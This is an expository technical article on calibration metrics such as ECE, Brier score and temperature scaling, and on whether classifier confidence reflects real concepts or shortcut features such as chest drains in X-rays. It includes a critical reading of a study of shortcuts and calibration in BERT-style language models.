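# Whether classifier confidence tracks concepts or shortcut features

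## Confidence, calibration, concepts and shortcuts

A neural classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, into classes. It gives each answer with a probability, called its confidence, and people act on that number. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes medical systems that pass low-confidence images to a physician. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has little confidence about what lies ahead.

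Such uses assume that confidence depends on the thing in question, but it may depend on something else. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and a network that has learned to spot the tube can report high confidence in a collapsed lung. It will mostly be right wherever the tube and the illness occur together. Research on calibration compares confidence with accuracy, while research on shortcuts examines which features of the input the answer depends on. As recently as 2024, Bihani and Rayz wrote in *The Reliability Paradox* that nobody had thoroughly explored how calibration and shortcuts relate in language models.

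### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a driving network gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 to "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road". The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is "pedestrian", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. In two-class problems a network often outputs only the probability of the positive class, so a score of 0.1 for "collapsed lung" means a confidence of 0.9 in "no collapsed lung".

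The softmax guarantees only that the numbers add up to one. Any link to real frequencies has to come from training. Most classifiers learn by minimising the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct label. Guo and colleagues restate the standard result that this loss, averaged over the whole data distribution, is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels given the input. The guarantee is weaker with a finite training set. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, and its accuracy on new inputs may not match that extra confidence.

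### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition reads

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Nobody can check this exactly on a finite sample, because few predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

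$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gets 48 right out of 60 made at confidence 0.9, and 26 right out of 40 made at confidence 0.6. Accuracy in the first bin is 48/60 = 0.80, a gap of 0.10. In the second it is 26/40 = 0.65, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and taking absolute values keeps the two errors from cancelling. The gap between overall confidence (0.78) and overall accuracy (0.74) is only 0.04, half the ECE.

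A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here, (0.9, 0.80) lies below it and (0.6, 0.65) lies above it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, and its shape depends on the bin edges.

Errors can still cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin at confidence 0.8 contains 50 inputs of one kind, 47 of them classified correctly, and 50 of another, 33 of them classified correctly. The bin's accuracy is 80%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, even though the classifier is underconfident on the first kind (94% accuracy) and overconfident on the second (66%). Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes a rarely used "grouping diagram" that exposes such cases.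 It splits each bin into the two groups of inputs that differ most in accuracy, so it requires the input features as well as the scores.

ECE also evaluates only the probability of the predicted class. Lane distinguishes this top-label calibration from two stricter kinds. Class-wise calibration checks each class's probability separately, while full calibration requires all the probabilities to be right at once. The difference matters when an unlikely outcome is dangerous. A car may need to slow down for a 10% chance of a pedestrian, but top-label ECE does not check whether that 10% is accurate.

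Weather forecasters were working on calibration decades before machine learning. Concern about the calibration of neural networks dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues found ECE values of typically 4% to 10% across image and text tasks, and 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A 2005 study had found the networks of its day well calibrated. But according to Lane's summary, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that a model's structure mattered more than its size, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks), were among the best calibrated. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, but ECE is still used, and Penso reports it throughout.

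### Why calibration needs sharpness

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call such a forecaster climatological. Their remedy, which became standard, is to prefer the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. A classifier's sharpness is how far its predicted probabilities are from the base rate.

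*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a simple example. Inputs come in two equally common kinds, and the event occurs in 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A score of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, since the event occurs half the time overall. A score of 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second is also perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.25 for the constant score and 0.09 for the informed one. The difference of 0.16 measures the information lost by giving every input the same score, which no calibration curve shows.

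Sharpness does not show where a score's information came from. If the two kinds of input in this example are X-rays with and without a drain, the informed score is sharp and calibrated, but its only information about the lung is what can be inferred from the drain.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a network's confidence. Guo and colleagues introduced it for this purpose, and Penso describes it as still widely adopted. It divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. One chooses $T$ to minimise the log loss on labelled examples held back from training. With $T = 2$, the driving network's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 0.67 to 0.51. "Pedestrian" still has the largest logit, so the network's answer and accuracy stay the same. On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, temperature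 scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling leaves everything before the logits unchanged. If a chest drain raised the logit for "collapsed lung" before scaling, it still raises it afterwards, by the original amount divided by $T$. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that an adjustment based only on the score can repair the mismatch between score and frequency, but recovering information the score has lost requires changing the score or the representation underneath it. A low ECE after temperature scaling is therefore no evidence about which features the network uses.

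### Concepts and shortcut features

A concept is a property that people can name and that the classifier is meant to recognise, such as a pedestrian, a wing or a collapsed lung. It can be the task label itself, as when a classifier reports collapsed lungs, or an intermediate step, as when detecting a pedestrian is one reason to output "stop".

A gold concept label is a trusted annotation of whether the concept is present in an input, though how far it can be trusted varies. Penso notes that physicians disagree about the same image, and that software that extracts labels from written radiology reports adds its own errors. Labels for a suspected shortcut are no easier to get. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) used a chest X-ray dataset, CheXpert, that came without drain annotations, so they trained a second network to detect drains and kept only the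 images with its most extreme scores.

A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the concept, and may stop predicting the label elsewhere. In an influential 2020 account, Geirhos and colleagues described a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more exact definition, in which people decide which features are relevant to the task. A correlation between any other input feature and the label is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

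On this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Water in the background is a shortcut for telling waterbirds from landbirds by their build, but it is a legitimate feature for sorting pictures by habitat. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds a causal criterion for concepts, under which a spuriously correlated feature predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. For example, a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung, but a lung can collapse without one.

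The chest drain is a good standard example of a shortcut because the classifier's errors fall on the patients who most need a diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found drains in most of the collapsed-lung X-rays it examined, so doctors had already treated those patients. The classifier did far worse on the collapsed-lung cases without drains.

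Testing whether a classifier relies on a shortcut requires separating two kinds of test examples. In aligned examples, the shortcut points to the right answer (a collapsed lung with a drain, or a healthy lung without one). In conflicting examples, it points to the wrong answer (a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet, or a drain in a chest whose lung is not collapsed). Kina and Petersen built training data in which about three quarters of the cases were aligned and the rest conflicting, and trained a standard image network on it. They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network reached 0.995 on aligned cases but 0.23 on conflicting cases, well below guessing. Even though about a quarter of its training cases were conflicting, it usually scored a healthy chest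 with a drain above a collapsed lung without one.

In data that wasn't constructed for an experiment, a shortcut rarely matches the label completely. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a collapsed-lung classifier overall, 0.85 on the subset with drains and 0.77 on the subset without. That gap is consistent with partial reliance on drains, but it could also arise if the untreated cases are harder to see.

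### Reasoning shortcuts

A different failure appears in neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network estimates concepts and given logical rules turn them into the task label. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Training usually supplies only the right action, because concept annotations are expensive. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still gets every action right. The survey informally defines a reasoning shortcut as using concepts with the wrong meanings to get accurate labels that obey the rules.

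Confidence in the action does not show whether the network has swapped the two concepts. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the concepts are swapped, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1, which is also 0.92. Since the two versions give the same probability for every image, they have the same accuracy and ECE on the action.

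The two kinds of shortcut differ in how they can be detected. Conflicting X-rays expose a classifier that relies on the drain, because its diagnoses become wrong. The confused driving network's actions don't reveal its confusion in any set of street scenes as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues stress that the problem persists even with noiseless data covering every combination of concepts. If the rule changes, as when the same network is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it drives on when there are pedestrians in the road. Their survey, revised in August 2026, lists prevention without a large annotation cost as an open problem. Later sections return to its formal account of when such confusion is possible.

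### Three separate questions

Accuracy, calibration, and whether confidence responds to the concept are separate properties of a classifier, and a good result on one is easy to mistake for a good result on another. Guo and colleagues compared the 110-layer network of 2017 with an older five-layer network and found it more accurate but much worse calibrated. The constant score of 0.5 is calibrated but has no predictive value. The driving network with swapped concepts can be accurate and calibrated on the action even though its "red light" output responds to pedestrians.

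The third question needs a definition of its own. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies programs that choose a solving method from measured features of a problem, offers one that carries over. Split the input $z$ into core information and a spurious feature. Write $h(z)$ for the model's output and $\bar{h}$ for that output averaged over the spurious feature while the core stays fixed. The model relies on the spurious feature if $h$ differs from $\bar{h}$ with positive probability. Provided that in deployment the spurious feature adds nothing about the outcome $y$ once the core is known, the squared error splits in two:

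$$\mathbb{E}[(h - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h} - y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h - \bar{h})^2]$$

The last term measures the effect of relying on the shortcut. For the X-ray classifier, this is how much the score changes when the drain is added or removed and the lung stays the same.

A constant output would make that term zero, so insensitivity to the shortcut is not enough. The score must also change when the lung changes and the drain does not. Accuracy and label ECE on ordinary test data cannot establish either property, because both metrics need only task labels and can look good when the concept and shortcut nearly always occur together. Testing these properties requires examples in which one occurs without the other, or gold concept labels, which make it possible to compute an ECE for the concept predictions themselves.

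## Why a calibrated classifier can still rely on a shortcut

Standard training can produce a calibrated classifier that relies on a shortcut. When the evidence for the concept is imperfect and the shortcut carries extra information, the best possible classifier on the training distribution is calibrated and uses the shortcut.

### The argument from log loss

The predictor with the lowest log loss over a whole data distribution is the one that outputs the true probability of the label given the input, $P(Y = 1 \mid x)$. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this predictor is also calibrated. For example, among all inputs with a true probability of 0.7, 70% have the label.

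The next premise concerns what the input contains. Write $c$ for the evidence about the concept, such as the look of the lung, and $s$ for the shortcut feature, such as a drain. The best predictor can ignore $s$ only if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid c, s) = P(Y = 1 \mid c),$$

which means that the shortcut adds nothing for someone who already has the concept evidence. An ambiguous X-ray leaves doubt about the lung. If most patients with drains in the training data have a collapsed lung, the drain removes some of that doubt, and a predictor that uses it achieves a lower loss. So the best predictor on the training distribution uses the shortcut, and it is calibrated there.

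If an X-ray classifier relies on drains as a shortcut, checking its calibration separately for patients with and without drains would not expose this on the same data. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score must be nearly calibrated within groups if its loss is close to that of the best predictor with access to group membership. For squared error, the average calibration gap within groups is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. The bound is loose, since an excess of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.4, but in their experiments on income data and on pretrial defendants in Florida, ordinary training came fairly close to calibration for many groupings. They also note that a score that reports only each group's average outcome is perfectly calibrated within groups, so an X-ray classifier could pass the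 check by detecting drains and nothing else.

### Drains and lungs in numbers

Suppose the training data come from a hospital with equal numbers of collapsed and healthy lungs. Three quarters of the collapsed lungs appear with a drain, and one quarter of the healthy ones, the same split that Kina and Petersen built into their training data. A drain then raises the odds of a collapsed lung to 3 to 1, and its absence lowers them to 1 to 3. Suppose also that the lung in one particular image favours disease 2 to 1, and that drains and the look of the lung are independent among the ill and among the healthy. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

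- With a drain, the odds are 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or 0.86.
- Without a drain, they are 1/3 × 2 = 2 to 3, a probability of 2/5, or 0.40.
- Where drains carry no information, they are 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, or 0.67.

In logits, the multiplication becomes a sum: 0.69 for the lung, plus or minus 1.10 for the drain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses the same sum to combine predictions from stable and unstable features, on the grounds that unstable features improve predictions within a domain when the classifier adapts to that domain. The probabilities 0.86 and 0.40 are correct in this hospital but become wrong when the classifier is used elsewhere.

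To extend the example to all patients, suppose every lung looks either suspicious (2 to 1 for disease) or clear (2 to 1 against). The table compares three predictors. Each outputs the true probability of disease at the training hospital, given the evidence it uses. In the second hospital, drains are equally common among ill and healthy patients.

| Evidence used | Log loss, training hospital | Accuracy, training hospital | ECE, training hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | ECE, second hospital |
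|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung and drain | 0.52 | 75% | 0 | 50% | 0.23 |
| Drain only | 0.56 | 75% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Lung only | 0.64 | 67% | 0 | 67% | 0 |

All three predictors are perfectly calibrated in the training hospital, so each has an ECE of zero there. Their log losses differ, but the lung-only predictor has the worst, even though it is the only one that keeps its accuracy and calibration in the second hospital.

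The combined predictor does respond to the lung. For a patient with a drain, a suspicious lung raises the score from 0.60 to 0.86. But its answer follows the drain for every patient, because the drain's 3 to 1 evidence outweighs the lung's 2 to 1. It scores every patient with a drain above every patient without one, so its AUROC is 1 on aligned cases and 0 on conflicting ones. Kina and Petersen's network got 0.995 and 0.23. Even a predictor that uses the evidence ideally can produce figures that extreme if the evidence from the lung is weak.

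Kina and Petersen observed the expected errors in a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained medical-image model whose weights they left unchanged. On test data where drains were unrelated to the diagnosis, the classifier overestimated the probability of a collapsed lung for patients with drains and underestimated it for patients without. Its AUROC was 0.90 on cases where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and 0.64 on cases where it conflicted. This gap was much smaller than in their fully trained network, but large-scale pretraining did not remove the problem.

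### Calibration without the best predictor

Calibration does not require the lowest possible loss, so the argument can apply to real networks, which do not reach it. Błasiok and colleagues show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.8 with 0.7, would lower its expected loss. The drain detector meets this condition. For example, 75% of patients with drains are ill, so predicting any number other than 0.75 for them would increase its expected loss. A predictor can therefore be calibrated even if it ignores the concept and is far from the best predictor.

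Minimising log loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, spread evenly from −3 to 1 in one class and from −1 to 3 in the other. As the input increases, the true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth curve, so even its best fit is miscalibrated. Deep networks are more flexible, and a few extra layers could make any simple adjustment to the predicted probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that training large networks on plenty of data tends to make the simple adjustments that would lower the loss. They attribute the poor calibration of older image classifiers to overfitting on small datasets.

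### When the concept is perfectly visible

The premise about imperfect evidence fails if the image determines the label. With evidence from the lung of 1,000 to 1, the probability is 0.9997 with a drain and 0.997 without, so the drain hardly matters. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call such problems perception tasks. One example is recognising blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender correlates with hair colour. The best predictor of hair colour ignores gender. But when Puli, Zhang and colleagues chose the training settings without information about gender, ordinary training reached only 57.5% accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour with the lowest accuracy.

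One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to find simple functions first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class always showed a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The predictions depended entirely on the digit, even with larger networks, regularisation or ensembles. The 2026 paper reports that a method which builds on the strongest directions in a network's weights finds networks that use the photograph. Accuracy and calibration scores on the original data could not distinguish the two kinds of network, because both cues always identify the correct class.

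*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows mathematically how a model can learn an easier cue in place of a concept. The inputs are long strings of +1 and −1, and the label is fully determined by whether the first two entries differ. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples. It is easier to learn because it predicts the label by itself, while neither of the first two entries does.

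Early in training, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the network almost stops learning the concept. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if conflicting examples are rare enough, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the concept if the shortcut were absent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a linearised network at first learns the shortcut faster than the concept if the shortcut's strength, discounted for its imperfect correlation with the label, exceeds that of the concept feature.

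LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified version with a single neuron, and their result has a consequence for calibration. As long as the neuron has learned only the shortcut, the size of its logit settles at

$$\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which corresponds to a confidence of exactly $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the neuron is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. It is calibrated and ignores the concept. From there the concept weight grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$, about 0.40 for $\lambda = 0.1$ but 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.01$. The more reliable the shortcut, the longer this state lasts. In simulations with more conflicting examples, the full network did eventually learn the concept, though some of its neurons continued to carry the shortcut.

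Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias explains only the early part of training, not why the model fails to switch to the better feature later. Their explanation uses the margin, the logit multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). A positive margin means the answer is right, and a larger positive margin means more confidence. If a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on log loss converges towards the solution that keeps every margin above a fixed level with the smallest possible weights.

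In one experiment, one input always equalled the label. A second input, the shortcut, matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 inputs were noise. A small weight on the shortcut was enough to produce a large margin on the examples where it matched the label, and the model fit the rest by memorising their noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On a test set where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in 90% of examples, the model's accuracy was below 40%. Loss functions that discourage very large margins fixed the problem in this task. They also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

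This route to a shortcut does not by itself produce a calibrated model. The training loss fell to about one billionth, so the model's confidence on training examples was practically 1. On new data with the same mix of aligned and conflicting examples as the training set, its accuracy was about 90% on aligned examples and 30% on conflicting ones, or 84% overall. If it was as confident on this data, it was badly overconfident. Temperature scaling could correct much of this overconfidence without changing which features the model uses. The network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis received fresh examples at every step, so it had no fixed set to memorise.

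The concept is sometimes easier to learn than the spurious feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) brightened a single pixel in images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. They compared stochastic gradient descent, which tends to learn features one after another, with Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns them at more equal rates. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, so its bias toward simpler features protected it from the shortcut. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. Training settings matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a benefit from large learning rates in tasks where the concept is perfectly informative. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning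 rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points.

### What more data does

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) connects simplicity bias with the argument from log loss. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of the model, whose length is fixed, and corrections for its errors, which get longer with more examples.

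Suppose a shortcut model takes 1,000 bits to describe and uses 0.5 bits more than the minimum to encode each label. A model of the concept takes 5,000 bits and uses 0.1 bits more than the minimum per label. A third model, which combines the concept with subtle signs of where each image came from, takes 25,000 bits and encodes the labels at the minimum. The shortcut gives the shortest total description of model and labels up to 10,000 examples, the concept from there to 200,000, and the third model beyond that. More data first favours the concept over a crude shortcut, then favours a predictor that uses every correlation in the training distribution, which is the calibrated optimum in the argument from log loss.

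Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with watermarks. Across their configurations, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, and the trained networks switched more gradually than it predicts.

### *The Reliability Paradox*

The argument so far implies that a classifier with low ECE can still rely on shortcuts. *The Reliability Paradox*, by Bihani and Rayz, makes the stronger claim that language models with lower ECE tend to rely on shortcuts more. They trained five pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) on eight text classification datasets and averaged the results over five runs. Four datasets have two classes and cover film reviews (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA), hate in tweets, and irony in tweets. The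 other four have more than two classes and cover news topics (AG News), question types (TREC), emotion in tweets, and sentiment in tweets.

To identify shortcuts, they combined two measures of a word's importance. The first, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input and moves in small steps to the real text, adding up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. They kept the three words with the largest contributions. The second, local mutual information, measures how closely a word $w$ goes with a label $y$ in the dataset:

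$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if its most influential words were also in the top 5% of words for the predicted label. They then divided the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by the share of shortcut-cued predictions. They read a low value of this "trade-off" as heavy reliance on shortcuts.

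Bihani and Rayz report that more than half of each model's predictions were shortcut-cued on every dataset. They also report that lower ECE went with a lower trade-off, and that BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated but used more shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART. On AG News, between 92% and 97% of predictions were shortcut-cued, and all five models had an ECE of 0.01. On the hate dataset, the shares were similar, but ECE ranged from 0.36 to 0.48. They attribute the difference to the cues leading to the right label more often in AG News. This fits the argument from log loss, in which calibration depends on whether a cue predicts the label in the test data, not on what kind of cue it is.

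The main weakness is how Bihani and Rayz define a shortcut. They give "awesome" and the exclamation mark as examples in a positive review. But "awesome" is good evidence of a positive opinion, and a classifier that ignored it would be worse at recognising the concept. Any word that predicts the label well can enter the top 5%, whether or not its meaning is relevant to the task. They concede that some of the words in AG News are genuine cues. Their earlier survey, *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), noted that most work does not separate spurious words from genuine ones. Bihani and Rayz also treat 50% as the chance level, although the true level depends on how often top-ranked words occur in the texts.

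The results do not show the claimed pattern across models either. These are the averages of their figures over the eight datasets:

| Model | Shortcut-cued predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 0.21 |
| ALBERT | 82.2% | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4% | 0.17 |
| BART | 79.6% | 0.20 |

RoBERTa has the lowest average ECE and the second-lowest share of shortcut-cued predictions. BERT and BART have the same average ECE, although one has the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions and the other has the lowest. Results on individual datasets conflict. On CoLA, BERT has the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions (66.7%) and the lowest ECE (0.11), which is consistent with the claim. On TREC, BERT again has the highest share (97.4%), but its ECE is also the highest at 0.39, compared with at most 0.11 for the other models.

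The trade-off score can also create the reported link by itself. It equals the F1 score divided by the share of shortcut-cued predictions, so it falls when a model performs badly. On the irony dataset, RoBERTa and BERT have the two lowest ECE values, with F1 scores of about 34 and 39 out of 100. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, a model that gave every tweet the same label would score 33 on a balanced test set. These models had apparently learned little, and a model with about 50% confidence and 50% accuracy has a low ECE. BERT had the smallest share of shortcut-cued predictions on this dataset, but the trade-off score ranks it as the second most reliant on shortcuts.

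Some of the ECE values are hard to believe. On SST-2, the recovered F1 scores lie between 90 and 95, while ECE lies between 0.44 and 0.47. Confidence cannot fall below 50% in a two-class task. A model that was right 92% of the time and gave every answer at 50% confidence would have an ECE of 0.42. All five models have a higher ECE than the same calculation gives for their own F1 scores. To reach these values, a model would have to give right answers at close to 50% confidence and wrong answers at high confidence.

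The numbers would make more sense if the calculation had used the probability of the positive class instead of confidence. Correct negative answers would then count as correct answers with near-zero confidence, and a confident, accurate classifier would have an ECE near 0.5. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why ECE is much higher on the two-class datasets, where it ranges from 0.11 to 0.48. On the other four datasets, every value except BERT's on TREC is 0.11 or lower.

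A more direct test is to make the suspected cue point to the wrong answer. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* by planting clearly irrelevant cues. In one experiment on short texts labelled by emotion, they inserted the word "honestly" into none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. BERT's accuracy was 91.4% on the ordinary test set and 20.3% on a second test set with these rates reversed. Zhou and colleagues evaluated accuracy and F1, and also measuring ECE on the ordinary test set would show whether a model with such a large drop had looked calibrated beforehand.

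## Measuring confidence against gold concept labels

The ECE figures so far compare confidence with the task label. With gold concept labels, ECE can also be computed for the concept predictions, and the two values can differ widely. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured a label ECE of 0.02 and a concept ECE of 0.69 for the same neuro-symbolic predictor.

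### Three versions of concept ECE

A concept detector is the part of a model that outputs a probability $p_j$ that concept $j$ is present in an input. Its answer is "present" if $p_j$ is above 0.5, and its confidence is the larger of $p_j$ and $1-p_j$. After sorting $n$ images into bins by this confidence, the ECE for one concept is

$$\text{ECE}_C(j) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_j(B_m) - \text{conf}_j(B_m)\bigr|,$$

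where $\text{acc}_j$ is the share of answers that match the gold label for concept $j$.

This version mixes "present" and "absent" answers. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian probability of 0.9 to 100 images, 80 of which show a pedestrian, and 0.1 to another 100, none of which do. All 200 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 180 are right, so the ECE is zero. Yet the detector overestimates the chance of a pedestrian by 0.1 in both groups. Binning by $p_j$ instead and comparing it with the share of images that show the concept gives an ECE of 0.1.

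A model with $k$ concepts needs a summary, and the simplest is the average:

$$\text{mECE}_C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{ECE}_C(j)$$

Averaging ECE across concepts can hide poor calibration on one concept. If 19 concepts in a driving system have an ECE of 0.02 and "pedestrian" has 0.60, the average is 0.05. One can instead pool the predictions for all concepts in one set of bins, as Marconato and colleagues did where a single network reads every digit or object. Overconfidence on one concept can then cancel underconfidence on another, so with the same bins the pooled ECE is never higher than the average. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) therefore warns against reading its pooled ECE and Brier scores as risks for particular concepts.

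The third version treats the concepts as one joint answer, which is right only if every concept in it is right. With $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ for the most probable combination and $\mathbf{c}$ for the gold one, it is

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Bigl|\text{share of } B_m \text{ with } \hat{\mathbf{c}} = \mathbf{c} \;-\; \text{average } p(\hat{\mathbf{c}} \mid x) \text{ in } B_m\Bigr|.$$

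Many models treat concepts as independent and multiply their probabilities, so ten concepts that are each calibrated at 0.9 get a joint confidence of 0.35. If the errors always fall on the same images, all ten answers are right 90% of the time, and the joint ECE is 0.55 even though each concept has an ECE of zero. Joint ECE also doesn't show which concept causes the error, and it becomes uninformative when there are many concepts. With 112 concepts, each right 95% of the time independently of the others, all of them are right on only 0.3% of images, so any joint confidence near zero looks calibrated.

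*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) defines full calibration, an even stricter standard, as calibration that holds among all cases with the same probability vector. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, that vector has more than a million entries, one for each combination, so nobody can check full calibration directly.

Published figures therefore need careful reading. For one model on driving images, Marconato and colleagues report a concept ECE of 0.58 overall but at most 0.14 in each of their three groups of concepts. If these were all averages of the same per-concept values, the overall figure could not exceed the highest group figure, so the calculations probably differed.

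### Accuracy, F1, Brier score and log loss

Suppose a concept is present in 10% of images. The first detector in the table outputs 0.10 for every image. The second outputs 0.70 for a tenth of the images and 0.033 for the rest, and these numbers match how often the concept is present in each group. The third splits the images into the same two groups but outputs 0.99 and 0.01.

| Detector's output | Accuracy | F1 | Brier score | Log loss | Concept ECE |
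|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.10 | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.70 or 0.033 | 94% | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 94% | 0.70 | 0.059 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

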